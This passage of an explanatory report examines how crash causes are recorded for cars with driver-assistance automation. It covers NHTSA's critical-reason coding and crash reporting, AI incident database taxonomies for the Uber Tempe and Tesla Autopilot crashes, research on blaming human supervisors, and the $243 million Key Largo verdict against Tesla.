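4. Associated factors, meaning anything else present that might have mattered. Researchers could list several of these, but did not judge whether they had contributed.

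A crash normally got only one critical reason, because the model treats a crash as a single chain of events, with only one link immediately before the critical event. This also suited NHTSA's aim of helping engineers develop and evaluate crash-avoidance technology. Someone designing a lane-departure warning mostly needs to know what went wrong in the last few seconds before a crash.

NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2018), a fact sheet on the survey, reports that researchers assigned the critical reason to drivers in 94% of crashes, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Vehicles, the environment and unknown reasons each accounted for about 2%. Of the driver reasons, 41% were recognition errors such as inattention and 33% were decision errors such as driving too fast for the conditions.

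NHTSA warned in the fact sheet that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", or as an assignment of fault. In its 2008 report, NHTSA also said that the choice of reason could be subjective. Many people have ignored the warning, as Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) complained. A Maine resident who wanted to end mandatory vehicle inspections told state legislators that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%. The resident attached an earlier edition of the fact sheet, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), to the testimony. The survey is poor evidence for ending inspections because its researchers did not inspect vehicles in detail and mostly recorded faults they could see from outside, such as bad tyres.

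### How four causes become one driver error

One of the survey's cases shows how the single value works. The driver of a pickup truck tried to pass a minivan on a curving highway in the rain. The truck's rear tyres had only 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The driver accelerated, felt the rear of the truck slip and lost control. The truck hit a concrete barrier and then the minivan.

| What went wrong | Listed as an associated factor | Chosen as the critical reason |
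|---|---|---|
| Worn rear tyres | Yes | No |
| Rain and a wet road | Yes | No |
| Unsuccessful evasive action | Yes | No |
| Driving too fast for the conditions | No | Yes, as a "driver decision error" |

NHTSA chose this case to illustrate a vehicle deficiency, but the headline statistic counts the crash among the 94% assigned to drivers, not the 2% assigned to vehicles. Better tyres or a lower speed alone might have prevented the crash, but only one factor can be recorded as the critical reason.

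Recording that a driver was going "too fast for the conditions" also counts the effect of the conditions as driver error, because drivers are supposed to slow down for rain. This may help explain why so few crashes are attributed to the environment. The survey estimates that it was raining in about 205,000 crashes. Researchers chose slick roads as the critical reason in only 26,000, and fog, rain or snow in 2,000. The difference doesn't measure coders' mistakes, since many of the crashes in the rain would have happened on a dry day too. But anyone reading only the critical reasons would greatly underestimate how often the weather might have played a part.

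Coders could assign the critical reason to something other than the driver. In another case, overgrown branches completely hid a stop sign, and a driver went through the intersection and hit another car. The driver was thinking about an appointment and didn't know the route well, but the researchers assigned the critical reason to the hidden sign.

NHTSA finished the survey years before Autopilot existed, so applying its method to supervised automation takes some extrapolation. A supervisor's job is to compensate for the machine's failures, as an ordinary driver compensates for rain. The problem would probably be worse with a supervisor, whose chance to act comes after the machine has missed something, so a coder looking for the last failure will usually find the supervisor's. For the San Antonio crash, the critical reason would almost certainly be distraction. The car's failure to detect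 the stopped Honda could at best be listed as an associated factor, along with the attention timer, which a glance lasting a fifth of a second could reset. Tempe would be harder to code, because Uber's software was still failing when the car hit Herzberg.

### What companies must report to NHTSA

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, collects information from companies instead of the police. It covers the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA lists in an attachment. Individual owners and drivers have no duty to report, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

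A company must report a serious crash on a public road if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. For Level 2 systems, a crash counts as serious if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, a tow-away also counts, and companies must report many minor crashes monthly.

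NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA defends the longer deadline by saying that its staff often took several days to follow up anyway. A tow-away alone no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable, so counts from before and after the change are not comparable. NHTSA also ended most duplicate reports and removed form fields that it described in the Federal Register as "not safety critical". It estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) that the new version exempted some crashes and did little about underreporting.

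According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the public files under the amended order include the company, the vehicle, the month, the road surface, what the vehicle hit, whether police investigated, and a narrative. A company that learns something new about a serious crash must update any of nine fields that the information affects: the vehicle's identification number, engagement status, source of the report, severity, damage, movement before the crash, airbag status, data availability, and narrative. None is specifically about the driver, although a company could put new facts about the driver in the narrative.

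The order's previous version had a field for the supervisor's role, "Driver / Operator Type". According to NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions*, it recorded whether the person responsible for the vehicle was a consumer, a test or commercial operator in the vehicle, or a remote operator, or whether no person was responsible. Another field recorded the highest level of automation engaged. With these two fields, an analyst could separate a crash like Tempe from one like San Antonio. But neither field would show whether the supervisor was watching, how long the automation had been running, what alerts the car had given, or who had decided that one supervisor was enough.

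The narrative could include all of this, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential, along with the version of the automation and whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argued that these redactions could hide critical details about how a crash occurred. Companies also don't have to look for further details once they have filed a report.

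NHTSA's definition of "engaged" includes cases where the car rejected an attempt to switch the automation on, and cases where the driver switched it off 25 seconds before impact. At 60 mph, a car would still have been over 2,000 feet away at that point. An analyst who counts every report as a failure of supervision will therefore include some crashes in which the driver was driving by hand.

### Why the counts are not comparable

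NTSB counted the Level 2 reports from July 2021 to December 2025. Tesla filed 2,439, about 85% of the total. Ford filed 35, and nine manufacturers filed fewer than ten each.

These numbers partly reflect how well each company detects crashes. Tesla's cars send it data, known as telematics, which Tesla listed as its source for 83% of its reports. Ford listed telematics for only two reports. One involved a test of a developmental system, and the other's description said that the driver had told Ford about the crash. Without the reports it attributed to telematics, Tesla would have about 415, and the ratio of its reports to Ford's would fall from about 70 to 1 to about 12 to 1. This comparison overstates the effect of telematics, because Tesla would have learned of some of those crashes in other ways.

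The remaining gap doesn't show that Autopilot is more dangerous than BlueCruise either. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many cars they have sold or how far people drive them, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports. NHTSA advises caution in comparing companies and warns that the data may not represent all crashes.

A company's duty to report begins when it learns of a crash, so it has little reason to look for crashes it hasn't heard about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, when its staff saw a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators asked about it. A report can therefore reach NHTSA weeks after a death and still meet the deadline. The data Ford's cars routinely transmitted did not include airbag deployments. In Philadelphia, the car's emergency system called 911, but the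 crash data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on.

The NTSB also found gaps in what the cars had recorded. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module did not record the crash, and the transmitted data stopped five and a half minutes before it. Ford suggested the car might have lost power, but police footage showed its hazard lights still flashing. Investigators knew where the driver had been looking because a separate module stored data from the driver monitoring system. In Philadelphia, the BlueCruise module worked as designed but kept only two seconds of data from before the crash. No federal rule requires cars to record whether Level 2 automation was on.

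The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably doesn't reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes or the factors behind them. It recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes and to record, among other things, when the automation was on and what alerts the driver received. Records of the alerts would be especially useful for studying supervision because they would show whether the car had prompted the driver to pay attention.

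### The case for driver codes

Driver codes are practical because officers can fill them in quickly and many correspond to traffic offences. A police force that sees many unsafe lane changes on one road can send a patrol there, but it can't change the design of an attention timer. Two officers are also more likely to agree that a driver changed lanes unsafely than that a manufacturer's safeguards were inadequate, and codes that officers apply inconsistently are of little use for comparing crashes. But officers can agree on what a driver did without agreeing on why the crash happened. Even NHTSA's trained researchers, whose cases went through several rounds of review, had to use judgement to choose a critical reason.

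Most crashes also do not involve automation. NHTSA receives an average of about 640 Level 2 crash reports a year, compared with more than six million police-reported crashes. The reports leave out minor crashes and an unknown number of serious ones, but even a hundred times as many would be about 1% of the total. Redesigning every police form around so few crashes would be hard to justify.

Driver codes can be informative even when automation was on. In Philadelphia, codes for alcohol, speeding and phone use would cover much of what went wrong. They work less well for San Antonio, where "distraction" would be accurate but would equally describe a driver who crashed while looking at a map and steering by hand. Officials could respond to both crashes with a campaign against distracted driving, but only the San Antonio crash gives them a reason to examine how the car checked the driver's attention.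 This difference matters more as the technology spreads. Lane centring was present in 54% of 2023-model vehicles in a study that NTSB cites, which covered manufacturers representing 80% of the US passenger fleet but not Tesla.

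## How AI incident databases code the same crashes

Road-crash records often attribute crashes to the driver, but AI incident databases can attribute the same crashes to the AI. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. The AI Incident Database's *Uber AV Killed Pedestrian in Arizona* lists "AI" as the main cause of that crash and "lack of capability or robustness" as the risk.

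### The entry for Tempe

The AI Incident Database is a non-profit catalogue of harm and near misses involving AI. It opened in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, according to Hoffmann (2025) in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. Editors group news articles and other public documents about an event under one number, then write a title and a short description. Researchers can add their own sets of codes, known as taxonomies. The database supports several because reasonable people can classify the same incident differently, as McGregor (2021) explained in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*.

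The Tempe crash is incident 4, with 25 reports attached. Its description is a single sentence about an Uber vehicle "in autonomous mode" that struck and killed a pedestrian. Another line lists Uber as the developer and deployer of the AI system, and Herzberg and pedestrians as those harmed. Neither mentions the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. But eight of the 25 reports' headlines refer to the driver or operator, and six of those say she was, or may have been, watching television.

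The codes for cause come from a taxonomy developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and software assigned them. One field, called "entity", records the main cause. The AI Incident Database defines three values for it:

- "AI" means that the risk arises from the system's own decisions or actions.
- "Human" covers human actions such as choosing poor training data, designing a system maliciously or using one improperly.
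- "Other" is for cases that fit neither value or are ambiguous.

"AI" is a defensible code for the Tempe crash, where the software failed to predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. But it leaves out the operator and Uber's decisions to delay emergency braking and put only one person in the car. Coding the crash as "Human" would not help much, because that could equally mean an operator looking at a phone or a manager who never checked on her. "Other" might suit a crash with several interacting causes, but only 8 of 988 classified incidents have that code, compared with 699 for "AI" and 281 for "Human".

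The timing code for Tempe, "post-deployment", looks wrong. The taxonomy's creators interpreted that term as the period when end users, not just developers, are using a product. Uber's car was a prototype that its own staff were testing. An analyst who used this field to find accidents during testing would miss Tempe, the best-known one.

### The Tesla entries

Two of the MIT taxonomy's 23 risk categories could plausibly describe a driver-assistance crash. Category 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", covers systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions. Category 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", covers users who trust or rely on AI, including harm from inappropriate use in critical situations. Much of the second definition concerns emotional dependence and weaker social ties, so it was probably written with chatbots in mind more than cars. Even so, the definition is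 close to what the NTSB means by overreliance on automation.

The AI Incident Database has an entry for the Mountain View crash, *Tesla Model X on Autopilot Crashed into California Highway Barrier, Killing Driver*, and two for Delray Beach, *Tesla on Autopilot Crashed into Trailer Truck in Florida, Killing Driver* and *Model 3 Tesla on Autopilot Crashed into a Truck in Florida*. It also has an entry for Williston and a collection of Autopilot crashes that includes both Williston and Mountain View.

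| Incident number | Crash | Named in the NTSB's probable cause | MIT entity | MIT risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tempe, 2018 | Operator | AI | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness |
| 52 | Williston, 2016 | Truck driver and car driver | Human | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use |
| 321 | Mountain View, 2018 | Autopilot and car driver | AI | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness |
| 353 | Delray Beach, 2019 | Truck driver and car driver | AI | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness |
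| 230 | Delray Beach again | Truck driver and car driver | AI | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness |
| 20 | Collection of Autopilot crashes | Varies | AI | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness |

Another entry, *Tesla on Autopilot Fatally Crashed into Parked Fire Truck in Indiana*, also has the risk code 7.3. These are only some of the database's Tesla entries, but they don't support the idea that it generally attributes crashes to the human.

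The exception, Williston, is hard to explain. Many of its articles reported that the driver, Joshua Brown, had been watching a Harry Potter film, although one witness told investigators that he saw and heard no video in the car just after the crash. Those articles may have led the classifier to choose "Human", but the articles on Tempe gave similar prominence to *The Voice*, and the classifier still chose "AI" for that crash. The titles may have made a difference, since Williston's includes "while Watching Movie" and Tempe's mentions no operator.

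The MIT codes for the Williston and Delray Beach crashes differ, although the two crashes were almost the same. A researcher who relied on these codes would conclude that a person caused the Williston crash and software caused the one in Delray Beach. The NTSB's report on Delray Beach, which is attached to incident 353, lists two drivers in its probable cause, but the entity code reflects neither.

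An incident's description sometimes includes details that its codes can't record. According to the AI Incident Database, neither Autopilot nor the driver slowed a Tesla until seconds before it hit a pickup truck in California in 2019. If the entity field allows only one value, a classifier has to leave out either Autopilot or the driver, or choose "Other".

Few incidents in the database are coded as human-computer interaction. The five most common risk domains account for 948 of the 988 classified incidents, which leaves at most 40 for the other two domains, human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harm, assuming one domain per incident. The malicious-misuse domain has 283, so most of the 281 incidents with the entity code "Human" are probably scams, deepfakes and other deliberate misuse, and few can involve a person who was supposed to be watching a machine.

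### Room for a supervisor in other schemes

The database's first taxonomy, launched in 2021, came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Georgetown students did the coding. One field asks which types of AI failure, if any, describe the incident, and coders can choose more than one:

- Specification: the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator really intended.
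- Robustness: the system operated unsafely because of its environment or the inputs it received.
- Assurance: people could not adequately monitor or control the system while it was operating.

A supervisor's failure fits best under assurance. For example, the Uber software did not alert its operator during the one-second braking delay, which made timely control harder. The fit is imperfect because the definition covers whether people could monitor the system, not whether anyone did. The coders chose specification and robustness, not assurance, for both Williston and the collection of Autopilot crashes.

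Another field records how independently the system works. "Medium" autonomy means that the system makes a decision and a human oversees the resulting action, while "high" means that no human is involved in carrying it out. Autopilot is plainly "medium" under these definitions, since its driver has to supervise it. The collection is coded "medium", but Williston is coded "high", so its coder had in effect ruled out a human supervisor before considering what went wrong.

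A more promising field in the AI Incident Database's definitions for this taxonomy lists up to three parties that had operational control over the system "or control over those who did". For the Tempe crash, a coder could enter both Vasquez and Uber, which would at least preserve the relationship between a supervisor and an employer. The field would not record what either did or failed to do.

CSET's second taxonomy focuses on harm. According to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, its developers mainly wanted to establish whether AI was involved in harm, to separate actual harm from near misses, and to make coders more consistent. The taxonomy is little use for finding causes, and some of its entries are wrong. The Williston entry lists zero lives lost and no identifiable victim, perhaps because nobody replaced the default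 values.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers causes in much more detail, but only technical ones. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, describes the process. An annotator first identifies what the AI system was meant to do, such as driving a car. The annotator then uses earlier incidents with the same goal, together with expert knowledge, to infer the system's methods and the likely technical causes of its failure. The annotator supports each label with text from the reports and marks it "known" or "potential".

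In the first 41 incidents they annotated, Pittaras and McGregor assigned an average of 3.8 technical failure causes per incident. A field that accepts several causes can still leave out the supervisor if every option is technical. Annotators could mention an inattentive driver in their free-text comments, but nobody could count those cases without reading the comments. This gap matters because autonomous driving is the most common known goal in the taxonomy, with 37 incidents, according to the AI Incident Database's *What is the GMF Taxonomy?* The gap could also persist if annotators look up similar incidents, since they would start coding new crashes from the technical labels on old ones.

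Pittaras and McGregor acknowledged these limits. They marked just over half of their labels "potential" because press reports include little detail about how a system works. They wrote that incidents usually have many kinds of cause, and they planned to add perspectives from specialists in human factors and governance.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate monitor that automatically collects and classifies news stories about AI. Each entry has a machine-written summary and a short explanation of why the event counts as an incident or a hazard. The explanation is the most useful part for studying causes, but it is imprecise. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Linked to Hundreds of Crashes and 17 Deaths* (2023) attributes harm in at least 736 crashes to the system's "malfunction or misuse", which combines the two causes an analyst would most want to separate.

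Free text lets the monitor describe unusual cases. OECD's *Intoxicated Driver Relies on Tesla Autopilot, Car Stops on Florida Highway* (2026) describes a driver who fell asleep while Autopilot was on. The car detected that she was unresponsive and stopped. A single code for "AI" or "Human" could not express both that the supervisor failed completely and that a safeguard worked. But the summary in OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Failure and Data Suppression Lead to Fatal Crash* (2026), about a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, does not mention the driver. It reports that Tesla was "partially liable" but not who else was.

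Automatic classification can also assign a cause too early. One day after the fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* (2026) linked the death directly to a car "operating under Autopilot", which was the driver's account. The AI Incident Database's more careful description includes both the driver's statement and a Tesla executive's later claim that the driver had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator.

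### A category for failed human oversight

Unlike these schemes, Hoffmann's study for CSET has a category for a supervisor who failed to correct a machine. Hoffmann proposes six ways in which AI leads to harm, three intentional and three unintentional. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, which arises when a system works as intended but in an unsuitable setting.

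Hoffmann developed the categories from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already reviewed. Because those incidents were not randomly selected, Hoffmann then tested the categories on a random sample of 200 from the AI Incident Database. AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents, and failed human oversight contributed to far fewer. The 89 incidents are about 45% of the sample, with a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points for the database as a whole. An incident could have several mechanisms, so the 89 may include cases in which a supervisor also failed.

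Hoffmann defines failures of human oversight as harm from the failure of "human-machine-teams". This broad category includes people who review an algorithm's recommendations, such as staff checking a voice-recognition system's accusations of cheating, as well as drivers who monitor a car. Its advantage over "driver inattention" is that it would give coders a reason to look beyond the driver, because Hoffmann explains these failures in terms of cognitive biases, institutional pressure and system design.

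Hoffmann, a CSET researcher, cites driver-assistance crashes as examples of both AI failure and failed oversight. For AI failure, Hoffmann cites the collection of Autopilot crashes, and for failed oversight, Tempe, Mountain View, Delray Beach and two other Tesla crashes. Mountain View is also in the collection, so it illustrates both categories, which is sensible because Autopilot steered out of the lane and the driver did not respond. In contrast, the MIT codes for Tempe, Mountain View and Delray Beach point only to the software.

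These examples don't show how Hoffmann would code driver-assistance crashes in general, because they may not have been in the random sample. Level 2 drivers are also not supposed to wait for a handover, and the hazards in NHTSA's emergency-scene crashes were typically visible for several seconds. This weakens Hoffmann's argument that drivers had too little time to react because Autopilot often handed them control less than a second before impact, and it makes the late handover less important than why the drivers had not already acted.

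### How reliable the codes are

All of these codes rest mainly on public reports, which journalists often write before anyone has investigated. The first article attached to incident 4 wrongly places Herzberg at a crosswalk. None of the 25 reports is the NTSB's final report, although one is a news story about the NTSB's findings. Hoffmann warns that the database over-represents incidents that attract attention. A self-driving car that kills someone is more newsworthy than a company that stops checking its video footage, so coders will usually know more about the car.

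Editors' choices also affect the counts. The five Tesla entries in the table include two for Delray Beach, while Williston and Mountain View each appear both separately and in the collection, so counting entries as crashes would count all three twice. Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the database, explain that reports on vehicle crashes often lack the technical detail needed to tell events apart, and that news stories and investigations sometimes group many together. They also note that establishing cause means judging what would have happened if the AI had behaved differently, which nobody can observe.

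It is hard to say how often two coders would agree. Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement over CSET's harm taxonomy without eliminating it, but they give no figures. Hoffmann reports no check by a second coder. The AI Incident Database keeps a separate record from one annotator for the collection of Autopilot crashes, so some of the data for such a check may exist. The MIT codes differ for Williston and Delray Beach, so it would be unwise to read much into any single code or to treat a small difference between totals as a trend.

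AI incident databases tend to code software as the cause because it is the one thing every entry has in common. Editors include an event because someone alleges that an AI system was involved. A police officer, by contrast, fills in a crash form for each vehicle and usually has a driver to record. Road records therefore tend to focus on the driver and AI records on the software, and the fields in each mostly add detail about that part of the event. Linking the two for the Tempe crash would show an analyst that the operator was distracted and the program misread a pedestrian, but could still leave out Uber's decision to rely on one person's attention without checking it.

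## How courts and the public divide the blame

Police officers and database editors can name a cause, but they can't punish anyone for it or make anyone pay. Courts can do both, and they often rely on jurors, who bring ordinary ideas about blame with them. A cause code can easily blur three separate questions:

- What caused the harm? Anything without which the harm would probably not have happened is a cause, so one crash can have many.
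- Who is legally liable? A criminal court decides whether the defendant committed an offence, and a civil court decides whether someone owes compensation.
- Who deserves blame? The answer is a moral judgement that depends on what people knew, intended and were able to do.

Causing a crash, deserving blame and being legally liable can be separate matters. The driver who missed a stop sign behind overgrown branches helped cause a crash but hardly deserves blame. The intoxicated driver who fell asleep in a Tesla on a Florida highway does deserve blame, even though the car detected the problem and stopped. An insurer can be liable for a crash it played no part in causing.

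### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the moral and legal responsibility despite having had limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation even if nobody planned it.

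One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from another reading, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error in a headline. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

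The other is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. French investigators listed the crew's responses alongside system feedback and training, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

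Elish suggests that certification encourages this pattern. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Elish also observed that coverage of the Tempe crash shifted towards the operator after footage appeared of her looking down. The city's police chief had already told a reporter the day after the crash that Uber was probably not at fault.

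Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone combines two claims, that people blame the operator and that they are wrong to do so. Accidents in which the public blamed the manufacturer would count against the first claim. Elish offers one such case, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish attributes this to the story breaking nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault, and to technicians being unable to see the malfunction. Moral crumple zones should therefore be most common straight after a highly publicised accident in which the operator seemingly could have acted.

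Three or four well-known accidents can't establish how common the pattern is, and Elish doesn't claim that every automated system produces it. Showing that an operator was wrongly blamed also requires evidence about how much control the operator really had. Vasquez's prosecution is a good example of an operator being blamed alone, but it is harder to argue that she was wrongly blamed, because she could have put her phone away.

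### Experiments on blame

Experimenters can test the first claim by changing who was driving and keeping the crash the same. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, a 2018 preprint of an article published in 2020, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who was supposed to correct mistakes, and either could be human or machine. In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the primary driver made the mistake and the secondary driver did nothing, as in most of the crashes described so far.

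When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, and whether the driver was a human or a machine made no significant difference. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more. This held in both the first study, with 786 people in its main analysis, and the second, with 382. In the second study's regression results, a human supervising a machine scored about 70 out of 100 for blame, compared with about 60 for the car and its maker. When the human drove and the machine supervised, the human scored about 73 and the car and its maker about 49.

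Most of the difference seems to come from people excusing the machine. The car and its maker scored about 76 when the car drove alone, roughly 16 points more than when a human was supervising it. Participants considered humans and machines equally competent, so low expectations of machines don't explain the result. But the effect disappeared in a third study of 586 people, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

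Participants gave similar answers about blame and causal responsibility, so Awad and colleagues combined the two. If people don't separate blame from cause, they will probably read "probable cause: the operator's failure to monitor" as an accusation, despite the legal disclaimer.

An experiment in the Netherlands examined whether people excuse a supervisor who had little chance of avoiding a crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) gave each of 250 people one of five stories. In every story, a car drives itself successfully for a long time, then reaches a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails, and the car crashes. In one story the driver had been attentive. In the other four, the driver had chosen to look at the entertainment system or had let their mind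 wander, for either a short or a long time.

Participants understood that distraction made drivers less aware and less able to take over, but they still held the driver mainly responsible in every version. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car about 65 points below the driver and the manufacturer about 56 points below. They did not blame drivers significantly less when they considered them less able to avoid the crash, and they did not shift any of the blame to the manufacturer. Distracted drivers received about 10 points more blame than attentive ones, and whether they had chosen the distraction made no significant difference.

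Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable because responsibility should not exceed a person's ability to act. That argument is weak for a driver who spends several minutes reading the news, since people don't usually excuse an inability that someone brought on themselves. It is much stronger for a driver whose mind wandered, and strongest for one paying full attention. The finding that longer distraction made no difference is less certain, because the published description of the long daydream also gives its length as "a few seconds".

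The evidence for a bias against human drivers is mixed. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports that participants tended to blame the machine more than the human, whatever their roles. Awad and colleagues' contrary result is better supported, since it appeared in two studies with several hundred people each, but the conflict is a reason not to treat the bias as universal.

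News reports may also influence what the public believes. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* analysed coverage from January 2015 to August 2025. Distracted driving made up 28.7% of the contributing factors for cars with low-level automation and 9.8% for other vehicles. Drivers using automation may have been more distracted, or reporters may have been quicker to assume that they were. The reports gave only one contributing factor for about four-fifths of the crashes involving automation.

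Awad and colleagues inferred from their results that juries might be too lenient towards the makers of faulty automation. In 2025, a jury in Miami had to decide whether a maker of automation was liable.

### The Key Largo crash and the verdict

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. According to a summary of the case by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the Tahoe then struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Angulo, was seriously injured.

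McGee was a poor supervisor. According to Tesla's post-trial motion (2025), he was speeding, talking on the phone, and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. He was therefore controlling the speed himself rather than supervising how the car controlled it. He admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. They said Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on roads it was not suited to, it checked attention only through the steering wheel, and the car's automatic braking ignored hazards outside its lane. McGee had already settled with them, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million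 verdict* (2025) reported that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement. Tesla had some reason for confidence because it had won an earlier Autopilot trial, which Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes.

In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $70 million for Angulo and, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, a combined $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents. Tesla owed only its share of this compensation. The jury then added punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

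| | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million (33%) |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million (33%) |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| **Total owed by Tesla** | | **$242.57 million** |

The remaining $86.43 million of compensation corresponds to McGee's share. More than four-fifths of the $243 million Tesla owes is punitive damages, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the harm the jury attributed to the company.

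Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

### The arguments on appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. In July, business groups and the attorneys general of those three states filed briefs supporting Tesla.

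Tesla's boldest argument is that McGee was the only cause of the crash. His admission shows only that his inattention was necessary for the crash, and a crash can have several necessary causes, as the one in Tempe did. A better version of the argument is that none of the missing features would have helped, because McGee was already overriding the car with his foot. This is persuasive for automatic braking but less so for a limit on where Autopilot works, since a driver who has to steer may be less willing to search the floor for a phone. The plaintiffs needed the jury to accept a prediction about how McGee would have behaved, and Tesla objects that their experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, offered only speculation.

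The two sides also disagree about what counts as a defect. Under Florida law, whether a product is defective depends on the technology available when it was made. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the three missing features were not standard in 2019, ordinary buyers would not have expected them, and braking for hazards outside the lane could have caused false alarms. Tesla adds that no car of the time had all three. But General Motors' Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, already had two of them, a camera that watched the driver and a restriction to mapped highways, so those two were feasible, though uncommon.

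This legal test differs from the one safety investigators use. The NTSB compared Ford's 2022 car with Euro NCAP requirements from 2025 to learn how to prevent future crashes, whereas a Florida jury has to decide what the company should have done at the time.

Tesla also argues that the trial was unfair because jurors heard about Elon Musk's predictions for self-driving, other Autopilot crashes and Tesla's handling of data from McGee's car. The evidence about Musk and marketing bears on why McGee trusted the car. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that he believed Autopilot would prevent a crash. On the data, Tesla noted in its motion that the court had rejected a claim that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, but two months later, according to Electrek, Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations. Tesla had told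 the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered them.

The punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Tesla argues that Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of recklessness comparable to manslaughter, and that a state appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case on nearly identical evidence. If the court allows them at all, it still has to decide whether they are too large. Florida generally caps them at three times compensation:

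| Limit on punitive damages | Maximum | Total Tesla would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the full compensation of $129 million | $387 million | $242.57 million (no change) |
| Three times Tesla's share of $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |

Tesla and the three states want the cap based on Tesla's share. Tesla argues that the US Constitution requires the lowest limit. Under either approach, the jury's division of fault would also limit the punishment.

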